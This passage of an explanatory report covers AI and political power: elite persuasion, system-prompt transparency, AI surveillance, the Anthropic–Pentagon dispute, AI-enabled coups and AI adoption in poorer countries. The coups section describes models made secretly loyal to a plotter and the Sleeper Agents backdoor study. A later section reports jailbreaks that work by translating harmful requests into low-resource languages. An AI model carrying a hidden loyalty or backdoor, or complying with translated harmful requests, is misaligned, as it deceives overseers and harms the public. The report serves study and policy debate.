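*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) uses a mathematical model to examine how rulers would use persuasion if AI made it cheaper. In each period, a ruling elite chooses between two policies. Its preference depends on circumstances, which can change unpredictably between periods. The elite needs the support of at least half the public to enact a policy, and it benefits if it succeeds. It can raise or lower public support for a policy at a cost. The cost is the same in both directions and rises more than proportionally with the size of the shift, so moving 20%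 of the public costs more than twice as much as moving 10%.

An elite that cares only about the present never moves opinion further than it must, and never spends more than H. One that also looks ahead has a reason to keep the public divided. In Kunievsky's result, its best choice always satisfies

|p′ − ½| ≤ |p − ½|,

which means that it either leaves opinion alone or moves it closer to an even split. A divided public is cheap to tip either way if the elite changes its mind.

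For example, suppose that 90% of the public supports the policy an elite wants this year, and that next year the elite is equally likely to want that policy or its opposite. Let H be 1 and the cost be 16x², where x is the share of the public that the elite moves. A reversal next year would mean moving 40% of the public at a cost of 2.56, which is more than it is worth, so the elite leaves the consensus alone. If AI cuts the cost to 4x², the reversal costs 0.64 and becomes worthwhile. Two small moves cost less than one large one, so the elite starts reducing support this year, even though it currently favours the policy. With no discounting and no later years to consider, its best choice is to reduce support to about 77% now.

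The prediction depends heavily on the elite being unsure what it will want in the future. A government that will always want lower taxes has no reason to weaken a majority that already agrees. The model also assumes that citizens don't resent the manipulation and that the elite can set public opinion precisely, though Musk could not precisely set even Grok's answers. Kunievsky uses "polarisation" to mean only an even split of opinion, which can exist without hostility between the two sides.

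The result changes if two opposed elites alternate in power. Each still prefers opinion to be near the middle, where it is cheap to shift, but its rival can shift it cheaply too. Each may therefore try to build a majority too large for the other to afford to overturn, so cheaper persuasion can either increase or reduce polarisation. This version seems closer to a country where small groups can also use persuasive open-weight models. The version with a single elite fits better where one government controls the media.

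### Rules that would let outsiders check

When a company publishes its system prompts, outsiders can test what the prompts do. The New York Times could recreate earlier versions of Grok partly because xAI's old prompts were available. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that in late 2025 Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed nothing about the prompts of their leading systems. An edition from that summer said the same of OpenAI. Companies can object that publishing a prompt helps people get around safeguards. But they could keep the few sentences about subjects such as weapons confidential and publish the instructions about politics and news.

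Publishing system prompts works much better with an automatic, dated log of every change. The log would record a change that lasts a single day, while an auditor who tests the chatbot on one random day a month has about a 3% chance of catching it. A company that wanted to keep some text secret could give a regulator a digital fingerprint of each prompt, a short code that changes if a single character of the prompt does. The regulator could later demand the text and check that it matched. But a log of prompts would not reveal changes to post-training or search, so outsiders would still need to test the chatbot's answers.

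Frequent testing is feasible. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a project that put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. Access is a bigger obstacle. De la Fuente and colleagues tested five companies' models through developer interfaces, which may give different answers from the consumer apps. Meta offered no such interface, so they had to type every question to its chatbot by hand. Researchers therefore need permission to test the consumer apps automatically.

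Countries with less influence over AI companies may need audits most. During Japan's 2026 snap election, Miyazaki and Hall used 36,300 invented voter profiles to test the party recommendations of five models. They suspected that political advice would be less reliable outside the United States because the companies know less about politics and journalism elsewhere. Most governments can't afford to test this themselves. A multilateral institution could pay local universities to write the questions and run the tests, and publish the results.

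Letting governments decide which chatbots are biased would be risky. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, issued a statement on ideological distortion in AI. The New Republic, a left-leaning magazine, pointed out that the statement's only example of a company that might be tempted to distort answers concerned Anthropic, while xAI appeared once, in a footnote about advertising. Auditors can reduce this risk by publishing every question and answer, as Convovo did, so readers can judge for themselves.

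A right to switch would help people who dislike what an audit finds. Someone whose chatbot has two years of saved conversations loses a useful assistant by leaving. If the company had to hand over the history in a form that a competitor's chatbot could read, they would lose much less by leaving. But switching offers little protection if all the alternatives share the same slant, or if users never notice it.

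Existing international texts support most of these ideas in general terms. In 2021, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI, which says that AI systems should be auditable and traceable and that users should have access to diverse viewpoints. The Global Digital Compact calls on technology companies to make their systems more transparent and on social media platforms to give researchers access to data. Neither text is binding, and neither mentions system prompts or logs of changes to them.

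The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to undergo independent audits and to open data to approved researchers. These requirements apply to a chatbot only if it counts as one of these services. EU data protection law lets people move personal data they have provided to one service to another, and the Data Act makes it easier for customers to change cloud providers. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act has set a transparency rule for AI-generated text published to inform the public, as the Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026) explains. The rule is aimed at publishers and probably doesn't cover a chatbot's private reply to one person.

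At an event beside the UN's AI talks in Geneva in July 2026, the EBU called for AI companies to face enforceable accountability for the accuracy of AI-generated news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Governments would have to define accuracy carefully, because a ministry that can fine an AI company for inaccurate news might also fine it for accurate news the ministry dislikes. Requiring companies to publish prompts and log changes carries less of this risk, because officials can enforce it without judging whether any answer is true.

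## State surveillance and rulers' need for other people's cooperation

Governments can demand information that no chatbot company could collect, such as tax returns, border crossings and telephone records. Much of it used to go unread because governments had too few people to read it. AI removes much of that limit, and it may also reduce rulers' need for people in other jobs.

### What machine reading adds

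East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people in 1989 and had roughly twice as many informers, in a country of 16 million. Its staff opened letters, listened to recordings and compared index cards by hand, so they had to choose whom to watch.

Suppose a government can obtain every text message in a city of a million people, who each send 40 messages of 25 words a day, or a billion words in total. An analyst who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours can read 120,000 words a day, so reading everything would take about 8,300 analysts and, at $100 a day each, cost about $830,000 a day. A language model would process the same text as about 1.33 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, this would cost about $1,330 a day. That price is cautious for a small model, since OpenAI charged $0.15 per million input tokens for GPT-4o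 mini in 2024. Even at $10 per million, the model would cost less than a sixtieth as much as the analysts.

The model would also make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one message in a thousand, it would raise 40,000 false alarms a day. At two minutes for each, checking them would take about 167 people. The government would still need staff, but only 2% as many, and fewer staff means fewer people who might object. If each of n employees independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of telling a journalist about the programme in a given year, the chance that nobody does is

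0.999ⁿ.

That is 0.02% with 8,300 employees and 85% with 167.

The government also has to get hold of the messages. End-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, would prevent this unless the police broke into the phones. But encryption doesn't hide a telephone company's record that two phones were in the same building overnight, a bank's record of who paid for the train tickets, or a street camera's footage of faces at a demonstration. A detective could connect these records for one suspect in a few days, while software could do it for everyone at the demonstration.

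### Facial recognition and protest in China

Some of the best evidence that AI helps a government control its people comes from China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (*AI-tocracy*, 2023) studied whether local unrest led police to buy facial recognition, and whether the purchases then reduced unrest. They took 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. They searched almost three million government contracts and matched them to 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms. One police contract in Heilongjiang province required a system covering at least 30 million people.

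The researchers compared each prefecture (an administrative area below a province) with itself over time, adjusting for nationwide changes. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 events in a quarter, police purchases of facial recognition rose the next quarter by roughly 0.7 contracts (0.2 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7. Eighteen events is a lot for one prefecture, so a single small protest probably changed little.

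Unrest and purchases might both rise for another reason, such as rapid growth in a city. The researchers therefore looked at unrest they could predict from the weather, because a thunderstorm can keep protesters at home but gives the police no obvious reason to buy software. They used an algorithm to choose the best predictors from 18 weather measures and from whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. With this method, the estimated effect on purchases rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

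The purchases seem to have reduced unrest. Weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect in prefectures whose police had already bought more facial recognition. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, so the wealth or modernity of those places probably doesn't fully explain the result. Police agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer officers and moved towards skilled desk jobs.

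The firms also gained. Two years after its first police contract in a prefecture with above-median unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, including some for shops and other commercial customers. Its chance of starting to export tripled, though from a low base, since the researchers found only 176 export deals among all the firms.

Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. They also cannot tell from their data whether people became less angry or only more afraid to protest. Censorship might hide some events, but counts from Radio Free Asia, which the Chinese government does not control, were very similar to theirs.

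The study covers a period before language models could help censors as well as police. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for a language model that flags sensitive posts. The examples included complaints about rural poverty and about police officers who extort money from businesses. A keyword filter can catch a banned name, but a language model might also recognise an old proverb as a joke about a falling leader. It is unclear who built the system or how widely it was used, so the leak is stronger evidence that someone wanted to censor posts this way than that the method worked.

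Other governments can buy surveillance systems too. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same four economists as *AI-tocracy*, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import facial recognition from China, especially in years of unrest. It found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States. This doesn't prove that the imports weakened democracy, because a government that is already becoming more repressive has more reason to buy the technology. Companies in democracies also sell security technology. The deals in the *AI-tocracy* data include a German company's equipment for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao.

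### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the U.S. government fought openly over who sets the limits on surveillance. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

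Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department of War that lawmakers had not written existing law with AI surveillance in mind, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He did not oppose military work in general, and pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks.

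Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. His point about accountability was reasonable, since voters can remove a president but have no such power over Anthropic. The weakness of "all lawful uses" is that much surveillance is lawful partly because it used to be impractical. For example, American agencies have bought location records from data brokers without a warrant. A law that allows an agency to buy and read one person's records may also allow it to do so for a hundred million people.

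On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both dangerous and essential.

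Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred companies that work with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. He formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next day a senior official in his department emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here".

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also found that the designation broke the first of the two laws and that a permanent injunction was appropriate. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

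On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department under the second law. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether the company met the legal definition of a supply chain risk.

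The appeals ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work. By September the department was close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the matter was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

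Anthropic had less control over Claude than the argument about a veto suggests. Judge Lin found that it could not read the department's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The limits existed only in the contract, so Anthropic could not have detected forbidden surveillance or stopped it. It could refuse to supply the next model, but this would achieve little if a competitor supplied one instead. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater", though he was criticising a competitor.

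### Seizing power with fewer helpers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could remove a limit on rulers by replacing the people who can now refuse their orders. A president who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers to use force and officials to carry out orders, and any of them may refuse or warn others. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards. If AI did those jobs, a head of state or the head of an AI company might need very few accomplices.

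Davidson and colleagues describe several ways to remove these human checks. A leader could openly replace officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve their own interests, and an army might install it without knowing this. A small group with sole access to certain models could use them to plan a coup, break into computers and invent new weapons.

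The argument depends on machines replacing people in the use of force as well as in offices, which has happened only in part. Drones can attack a barracks, but people are still needed to arm and repair them and to arrest judges. Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned with more capable future systems. Armies have good reasons to adopt these gradually, such as keeping soldiers out of danger, so there may be no obvious moment to stop. The need for human cooperation is also a weaker safeguard today than it may seem. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the government used other commanders.

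The machines would also have to obey an illegal order. Today's models refuse some requests, but further training can remove refusals. It is harder to judge whether a model could be made secretly loyal to one person. Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. But a date is a simple trigger, whereas a model secretly loyal to a general would have to recognise a coup in circumstances nobody had foreseen, and the plotters could not easily rehearse the coup with the real army.

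Exclusive access to the strongest models already exists for short periods. A lead of a few months may be long enough to stage a coup, but other companies and agencies could oppose the plotters with models that are almost as good. The danger would be much greater if one developer got far ahead, perhaps by using its own AI to speed up its research.

The plotters would then have to govern. Doctors, farmers and power-station engineers could strike, and foreign governments could block chip sales. The workers would keep some power over the new rulers until machines could do most of their work. They would have less power in a country whose government lives mainly on oil revenue, because it already depends less on its citizens' work and taxes.

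A sudden coup by machines therefore looks unlikely with current systems. It seems more plausible that an elected leader would gradually replace officials who might object, and that no single event would make the problem obvious to everyone.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments use AI that refuses to break the law, have outsiders check models for secret loyalties, and buy from several suppliers. A contract for "all lawful uses" does not ensure that the AI will refuse illegal orders if the user alone decides what is lawful. A model that refused such orders would restore some of the protection provided by a colonel who is reluctant to carry them out, but it might refuse a legal order by mistake. The appeals court's majority raised a similar worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, Reuters reported.

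### Misled rulers and watchful citizens

Rulers who depend on fewer people also hear from fewer people. *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Farrell, Newman and the political scientist Jeremy Wallace, argues that AI may make autocrats' decisions worse. People in a dictatorship hide what they think, so its AI systems learn from misleading data. A ruler who trusts those systems may become more confident in a false picture of the country.

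Suppose that 30% of a town opposes a new dam, but nine in ten opponents praise it online because they know the police are reading. The posts would show only 3% of the town opposing the dam. A better model would measure that 3% more accurately but still miss the other 27%. If officials used the results to decide which complaints to investigate, they might never discover the mistake. This problem is a good reply to Harari's argument that central data gives dictators an advantage.

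Police need to know where people are to break up a march, and cameras record that whether or not people are honest online. A government can therefore get better at stopping protests while understanding less about their causes. But surveillance did not stop people in many Chinese cities from protesting against Covid restrictions in November 2022, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

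Citizens and journalists can also use AI to watch the state. In 2016 Brazilian volunteers built Rosie, a program that checks the expense claims of members of Congress and publicly flags suspicious ones. In 2023 the New York Times trained an AI tool to look for bomb craters in satellite images of southern Gaza, and its journalists checked the results by eye. A small newsroom could not have searched all those images without software.

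But Rosie works only because Brazil publishes the claims. A government can force a telephone company to hand over its records, while a journalist who wants the government's records may have to ask for them and wait. Software that reads records therefore helps citizens most in countries that already publish a lot, and least under the governments that most need watching.

### The Council of Europe's convention

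The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a treaty covering some of these uses for signature in September 2024. Unlike the Global Digital Compact, the Framework Convention on AI and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is legally binding on states that ratify it, once it is in force. The United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign, but signing alone does not oblige them to carry out the convention's duties. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council, have ratified it.

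The convention requires governments to assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights and democracy, and to consider whether to ban some uses. People must be able to complain to an authority and to get enough information to challenge decisions that significantly affect their rights. Governments must also try to prevent anyone from using AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a similar danger. The duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government may apply the same duties or choose different measures to address the risks.

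However, governments don't have to apply the convention, including its duties on risk assessment and complaints, to activities that protect their national security interests. These activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. The convention doesn't cover national defence at all. It would cover a city that uses AI to decide who gets housing benefit, but probably not an intelligence agency that reads a whole city's messages. The convention would therefore have done little to settle the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, even if the United States had ratified it.

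The European Convention on Human Rights, an older treaty with no blanket exemption for national security, gives Europeans some protection. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's bulk interception of messages had lacked adequate safeguards, including independent approval at the start. The court did not ban bulk interception. The United States is not a party to the treaty, so Americans must rely on their own courts. The two courts that heard Anthropic's lawsuits ruled on how the government had treated the company, not on whether it may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

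## What people in poorer countries gain from AI

More than one billion people use AI every week, many of them in countries that own few AI chips and have never trained a leading model. A Kenyan shopkeeper who gets good business advice from an American chatbot benefits no matter who owns the computers. But she needs access to the chatbot, and the advice helps her little if she cannot act on it.

### Who uses AI

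Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product in a given period. The estimates use anonymous data from Microsoft's own platforms, adjusted for other devices, internet access and population. The next update put the world figure at 18.8% for April to June 2026, according to RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลก* (2026). The United Arab Emirates had the highest share, at 73.3%, while Thailand had 13.4%. Microsoft also compares the Global North (rich industrial countries) with the Global South (developing countries).

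| Period | North | South | Gap in points | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI adoption between richer and poorer countries has grown in percentage points in every period, while the ratio has hardly changed. On these figures, poorer countries are adopting AI quickly but are not catching up.

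A ranking of countries by AI use cannot show whether the gap between them is closing, because one country climbs only when another falls, and a country can gain ten places while the leader pulls further ahead. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) nonetheless announced that the adoption gap was closing, citing the climb of countries such as Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica in its ranking of ChatGPT messages per person.

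OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) has better evidence. Since July 2023, the number of weekly users has grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia and in less developed countries. This is compatible with the widening gap that Microsoft reports, because these countries started from a low base. A country where use rises from 1% to 4% has quadrupled its use but gained only three percentage points, while one that goes from 30% to 40% has grown by a third and gained ten.

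Both companies sell AI, so an independent measure would be useful. OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses web traffic data to count visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It found 63% of Singapore's population used them in January 2026, almost the same as Microsoft's figure for that quarter. But it covers mostly richer countries, so it does little to confirm the numbers for Africa. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that Microsoft's coverage is also limited in parts of China. China has more than a fifth of the South's working-age people, so if Microsoft's estimate for China were ten percentage points too low, the South's average would be about two points too low.

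A person who asks one question counts the same in these figures as a programmer who uses AI all day. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* compared how much reasoning its models did per user in more than 70 countries with many ChatGPT users, and found that people in the leading countries used three times as much as people in the lagging ones. Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks use of Claude, found a much wider gap in September 2025. Singapore's use of Claude was 4.6 times what its share of the world's working-age population would predict, while India's was about 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. Claude is especially popular with programmers, which probably exaggerates the gap.

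### From access to a better outcome

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a chain from AI technology to access, adoption, diffusion and finally economic outcomes. A potential gain can be lost at any of these steps. Access means people could use a system if they chose to, adoption means they have made it part of their work, and diffusion means it has spread among firms, regions and countries.

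*UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports that about 24% of people worldwide, around two billion, still had no internet access in 2026. This explains much of the gap in AI use between North and South. Microsoft puts internet access at 90.1% in the North and 65.7% in the South. Dividing the AI users of early 2026 by the people online gives about 31% in the North and 23% in the South, which reduces the North's lead from 79% to roughly 30%. The calculation is rough because the two measures cover different age groups, but it suggests that cheaper data plans may increase adoption more than better chatbots would.

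Adoption can fail because of upfront costs, uncertain returns or managers who cannot see what the system is for. The UN panel reports that in 2024 around a third of teachers said they used AI, and that those who didn't use it mostly blamed a lack of knowledge and skills. Even successful adoption may take a long time to raise productivity. Electricity reached factories decades before it made them clearly more productive, because owners first had to rearrange the machines around electric motors.

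Whether people benefit from AI often depends on factors other than AI. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The panel credits both the screening and an existing care network, which gave patients follow-up treatment, with saving the sight of thousands. In a district with no eye clinic, the same software would detect the disease, but patients would have no treatment nearby.

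Suppose that 660 of a thousand farmers are online, half of those ask a chatbot about seed, the chatbot gives a good answer to four in five of them, and half of the farmers who get a good answer can afford the seed. Then 132 farmers benefit. A chatbot that was never wrong would raise this to 165, while loans for everyone who couldn't afford the seed would raise it to 264. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a better model may be a poor investment where another obstacle, such as the price of seed, stops more people from benefiting.

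### Trials in Kenya, Türkiye and Nigeria

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues tested AI business advice with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some received a WhatsApp mentor that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the others received a standard business guide. After several months, the mentor had made no significant difference on average. But owners whose businesses had been doing well at the start did about 15% better with it, and those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. An earlier version of the paper reported these effects as 20% and 10%.

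Both groups asked for advice, but the struggling owners' messages were about harder problems, which may be one reason for the difference. Plausible advice, such as cutting prices, may also do more harm to a shop with thin margins. The mentor increased inequality. If one shop earned $200 a week and another $100, these effects would change their earnings to $230 and $92, raising the ratio from 2 to 2.5.

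The evidence from Kenyan clinics is more encouraging. Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, built a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and red means a possible serious mistake. Researchers from Penda and OpenAI compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in 2025. In a sample of more than 5,000 visits reviewed by independent doctors, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

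The tool did little at first, because clinicians often ignored it. They left a red signal unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who could not see the signals. Penda then appointed colleagues to coach them and tracked how they used the tool, and the figure fell to about 20%. The early failure was therefore one of adoption, which management could repair. The effect on patients' health is less certain. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they felt no better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. OpenAI also helped evaluate its own product, and the reviewing doctors judged written notes, which a tool can improve without improving care.

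*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports how Bastani and colleagues tested AI tutoring with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Türkiye. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised with their assigned help, and then everyone took an exam without help. One group practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot. Another used a version instructed to give hints instead of answers and supplied with the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. A third group had only textbooks and notes.

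The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the tutor raised them by 127%. In the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the textbook group, which had no AI, while pupils who had used the tutor did about as well as that group. Many pupils had asked the ordinary chatbot for the answer. Pupils who used it also didn't realise that they had learned less, so asking them whether they were satisfied would not have revealed the harm.

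In a World Bank trial in Benin City, Nigeria, pupils attended six weeks of after-school English lessons with a teacher and Microsoft's Copilot. On the final test, they scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the comparison group, which would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. But the comparison group got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the teachers rather than Copilot.

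All these trials used versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in 2023 and 2024, so some of the results are probably out of date. The ordinary chatbot in Türkiye got about half of the maths problems wrong, and current models would solve nearly all of them. Penda's tool might now catch more mistakes. But better answers would not stop pupils from copying, and could make copying more tempting. Better advice may also do little for a struggling shopkeeper who can't afford to follow it.

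### Weaker answers in most languages

Most of the world's 7,000 languages get little attention from AI developers. Boechat reports that models do considerably worse in many African languages than in English or French. A model learns a language mostly from text, and some languages with millions of speakers have little text online.

The gap between English and other languages can close when developers have enough data and a reason to use it. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese on a test of general knowledge. GPT-4o narrowed the difference to nine points, and on a harder version of the test GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English, according to Microsoft. Such improvements attract users. Use of ChatGPT in South Korea surged after the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. But Japan and South Korea are rich countries with plenty of text online. Microsoft's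 *AI Diffusion Report* finds lower adoption in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where languages with little digital text dominate, even after adjusting for income and internet access.

People can also get round a model's safeguards more easily in some languages with little digital text, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. In 2023 Yong and colleagues did this just by translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 complied with 79% of the requests in at least one of these languages, compared with under 1% in English. OpenAI has had three years to fix this, but the cause remains wherever safety training covers mainly the largest languages. Swindlers can exploit the weakness, for example by running a mobile-money scam in a local East African language, which the UN panel says safeguards designed for other users may miss.

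A health ministry therefore cannot rely on a model's English scores. It can ask native speakers to write questions, including in the dialects that patients speak, and mark the model's answers. Few governments are likely to do this unprompted. According to Boechat, 83% of the OECD's mostly rich members have a body responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before using a system.

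### A Swahili model for mothers

Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan non-profit, runs a free text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers. A woman might ask whether swollen feet are normal, and the service has to recognise quickly when she needs to go to hospital. In 2023 Jacaranda built its own language model for such questions, called UlizaLlama (*uliza* is Swahili for "ask").

Jacaranda started from Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model whose smallest version has 7 billion parameters. It handled Swahili poorly and split Swahili words into many small pieces, which makes answers slower and more expensive. Jacaranda added a Swahili vocabulary of 20,000 pieces and continued the training on about 322 million pieces of Swahili text. Meta had used about 6,000 times as many, 2 trillion, to train the original model. Jacaranda then trained the model to follow instructions and answer questions.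 Staff can check a draft reply before it reaches a mother.

Meta and Jacaranda control different parts of this system. Meta owns the original model and licenses it to others, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask permission. Meta cannot switch off Jacaranda's copy. Jacaranda controls the Swahili version and has published its parameters, so a clinic in Tanzania can run it, as can a foreign company that wants to sell a competing service. Jacaranda also holds the mothers' messages. Kenya's data protection law gives the mothers the right to see, correct and delete their personal data, but no say in what the model tells them.

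Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, went further. In 2018, about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of Māori speech in ten days for its speech-recognition project. Te Hiku treats itself as the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner, and its licence allows only uses that benefit Māori. This stops a large company from taking the recordings and selling products built from them back to Māori speakers. It also makes the data harder for well-meaning outsiders to use, and a language with few speakers may need their help.

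### The panel's advice on capacity

UlizaLlama followed one of the routes that the UN panel recommended three years later, in its November 2026 brief on capacity. A country can use existing systems, adapt open models or build its own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The panel advises governments to start from the problem they want to solve and the resources they have, and considers the economy-wide gains from frontier models still uncertain. UNIN reports that systems for specific tasks have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture.

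The panel's most useful finding is that data and the rules for managing it have the highest reuse value of any investment, yet attract the least money. A set of a thousand medical questions in Hausa, with answers checked by Nigerian doctors, can test every model the health ministry considers buying over the next ten years, while a chip bought on the same day will be obsolete long before then. The questions also give the ministry some power over information, because it can check for itself how well a foreign model works for its patients instead of trusting the seller.

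The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* similarly recommends affordable "small AI" for local languages and needs. The bank has also warned that developing countries have only a narrow window to adopt AI (Fitzgerald, 2026, *World Bank warns developing countries have narrow window to embrace AI*). The warning may be true for a call centre that competes with foreign ones, but it is less convincing for a rural clinic. If the clinic waits two years, it will probably get a better and cheaper tool, although its patients would go without the benefits until then.

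A country with small systems would still depend on foreign models for some jobs. A model that recognises cassava disease from a photograph cannot help a central bank find flaws in its software. The panel's advice works best for clinics, farms and schools, where the problem is well defined and a mistake by a general chatbot could do a lot of harm.

Adapting a model also requires expertise, and a government that lacks it may turn to a foreign partner. Boechat reports that in September 2026 Morocco's digital ministry and the French company Mistral AI announced two tools that recognise Arabic dialects, including Moroccan Darija. Moroccans will be able to talk to a machine in the dialect they speak at home. Whether Morocco also gains control depends on the contract, especially on whether the ministry can keep the recordings and give them to another company later.

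### Whether use is empowerment

The trials show that AI can help people make better decisions. Penda's clinicians made fewer mistakes, and Kenyan shopkeepers who were already doing better earned more. A patient whose clinician catches her pneumonia in time gains something important and may not care who trained the model. But a company in California could take this benefit away without consulting her or the clinician.

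Giving people a say in how a system works can also make it more useful. In Türkiye, both groups with AI used GPT-4, but the version with teachers' solutions and hints avoided the damage the other version did to exam results. Students who used it still did no better on the exam than the textbook group. Teachers made this difference even though they could change only the instructions, not the underlying model. Users of an ordinary chatbot have less say, since they can complain or mark an answer as bad, but the company decides what to do about it.

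Poor users can put less pressure on a company by threatening to leave than most customers can, because many of them use free or very cheap plans and the company loses little revenue when they go. Japan's market is valuable enough for developers to compete over, but Malawi's probably isn't. If a chatbot answers badly in Chichewa, Malawi's main language, users may have no better one to switch to. Countries that share a language could ask for improvements together, as Kenya and Tanzania might for Swahili.

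Leaving an AI provider is also harder for people who have lost a skill. The Turkish pupils who did worse in the exam had come to depend on a chatbot after a few hours of practice. Penda's clinicians, by contrast, seem to have gained skill. The share of visits in which the tool's first signal was red fell from about 45% to 35% over the study, which suggests that they had learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool flagged them. They would keep part of the benefit if OpenAI raised its prices or cut off access.

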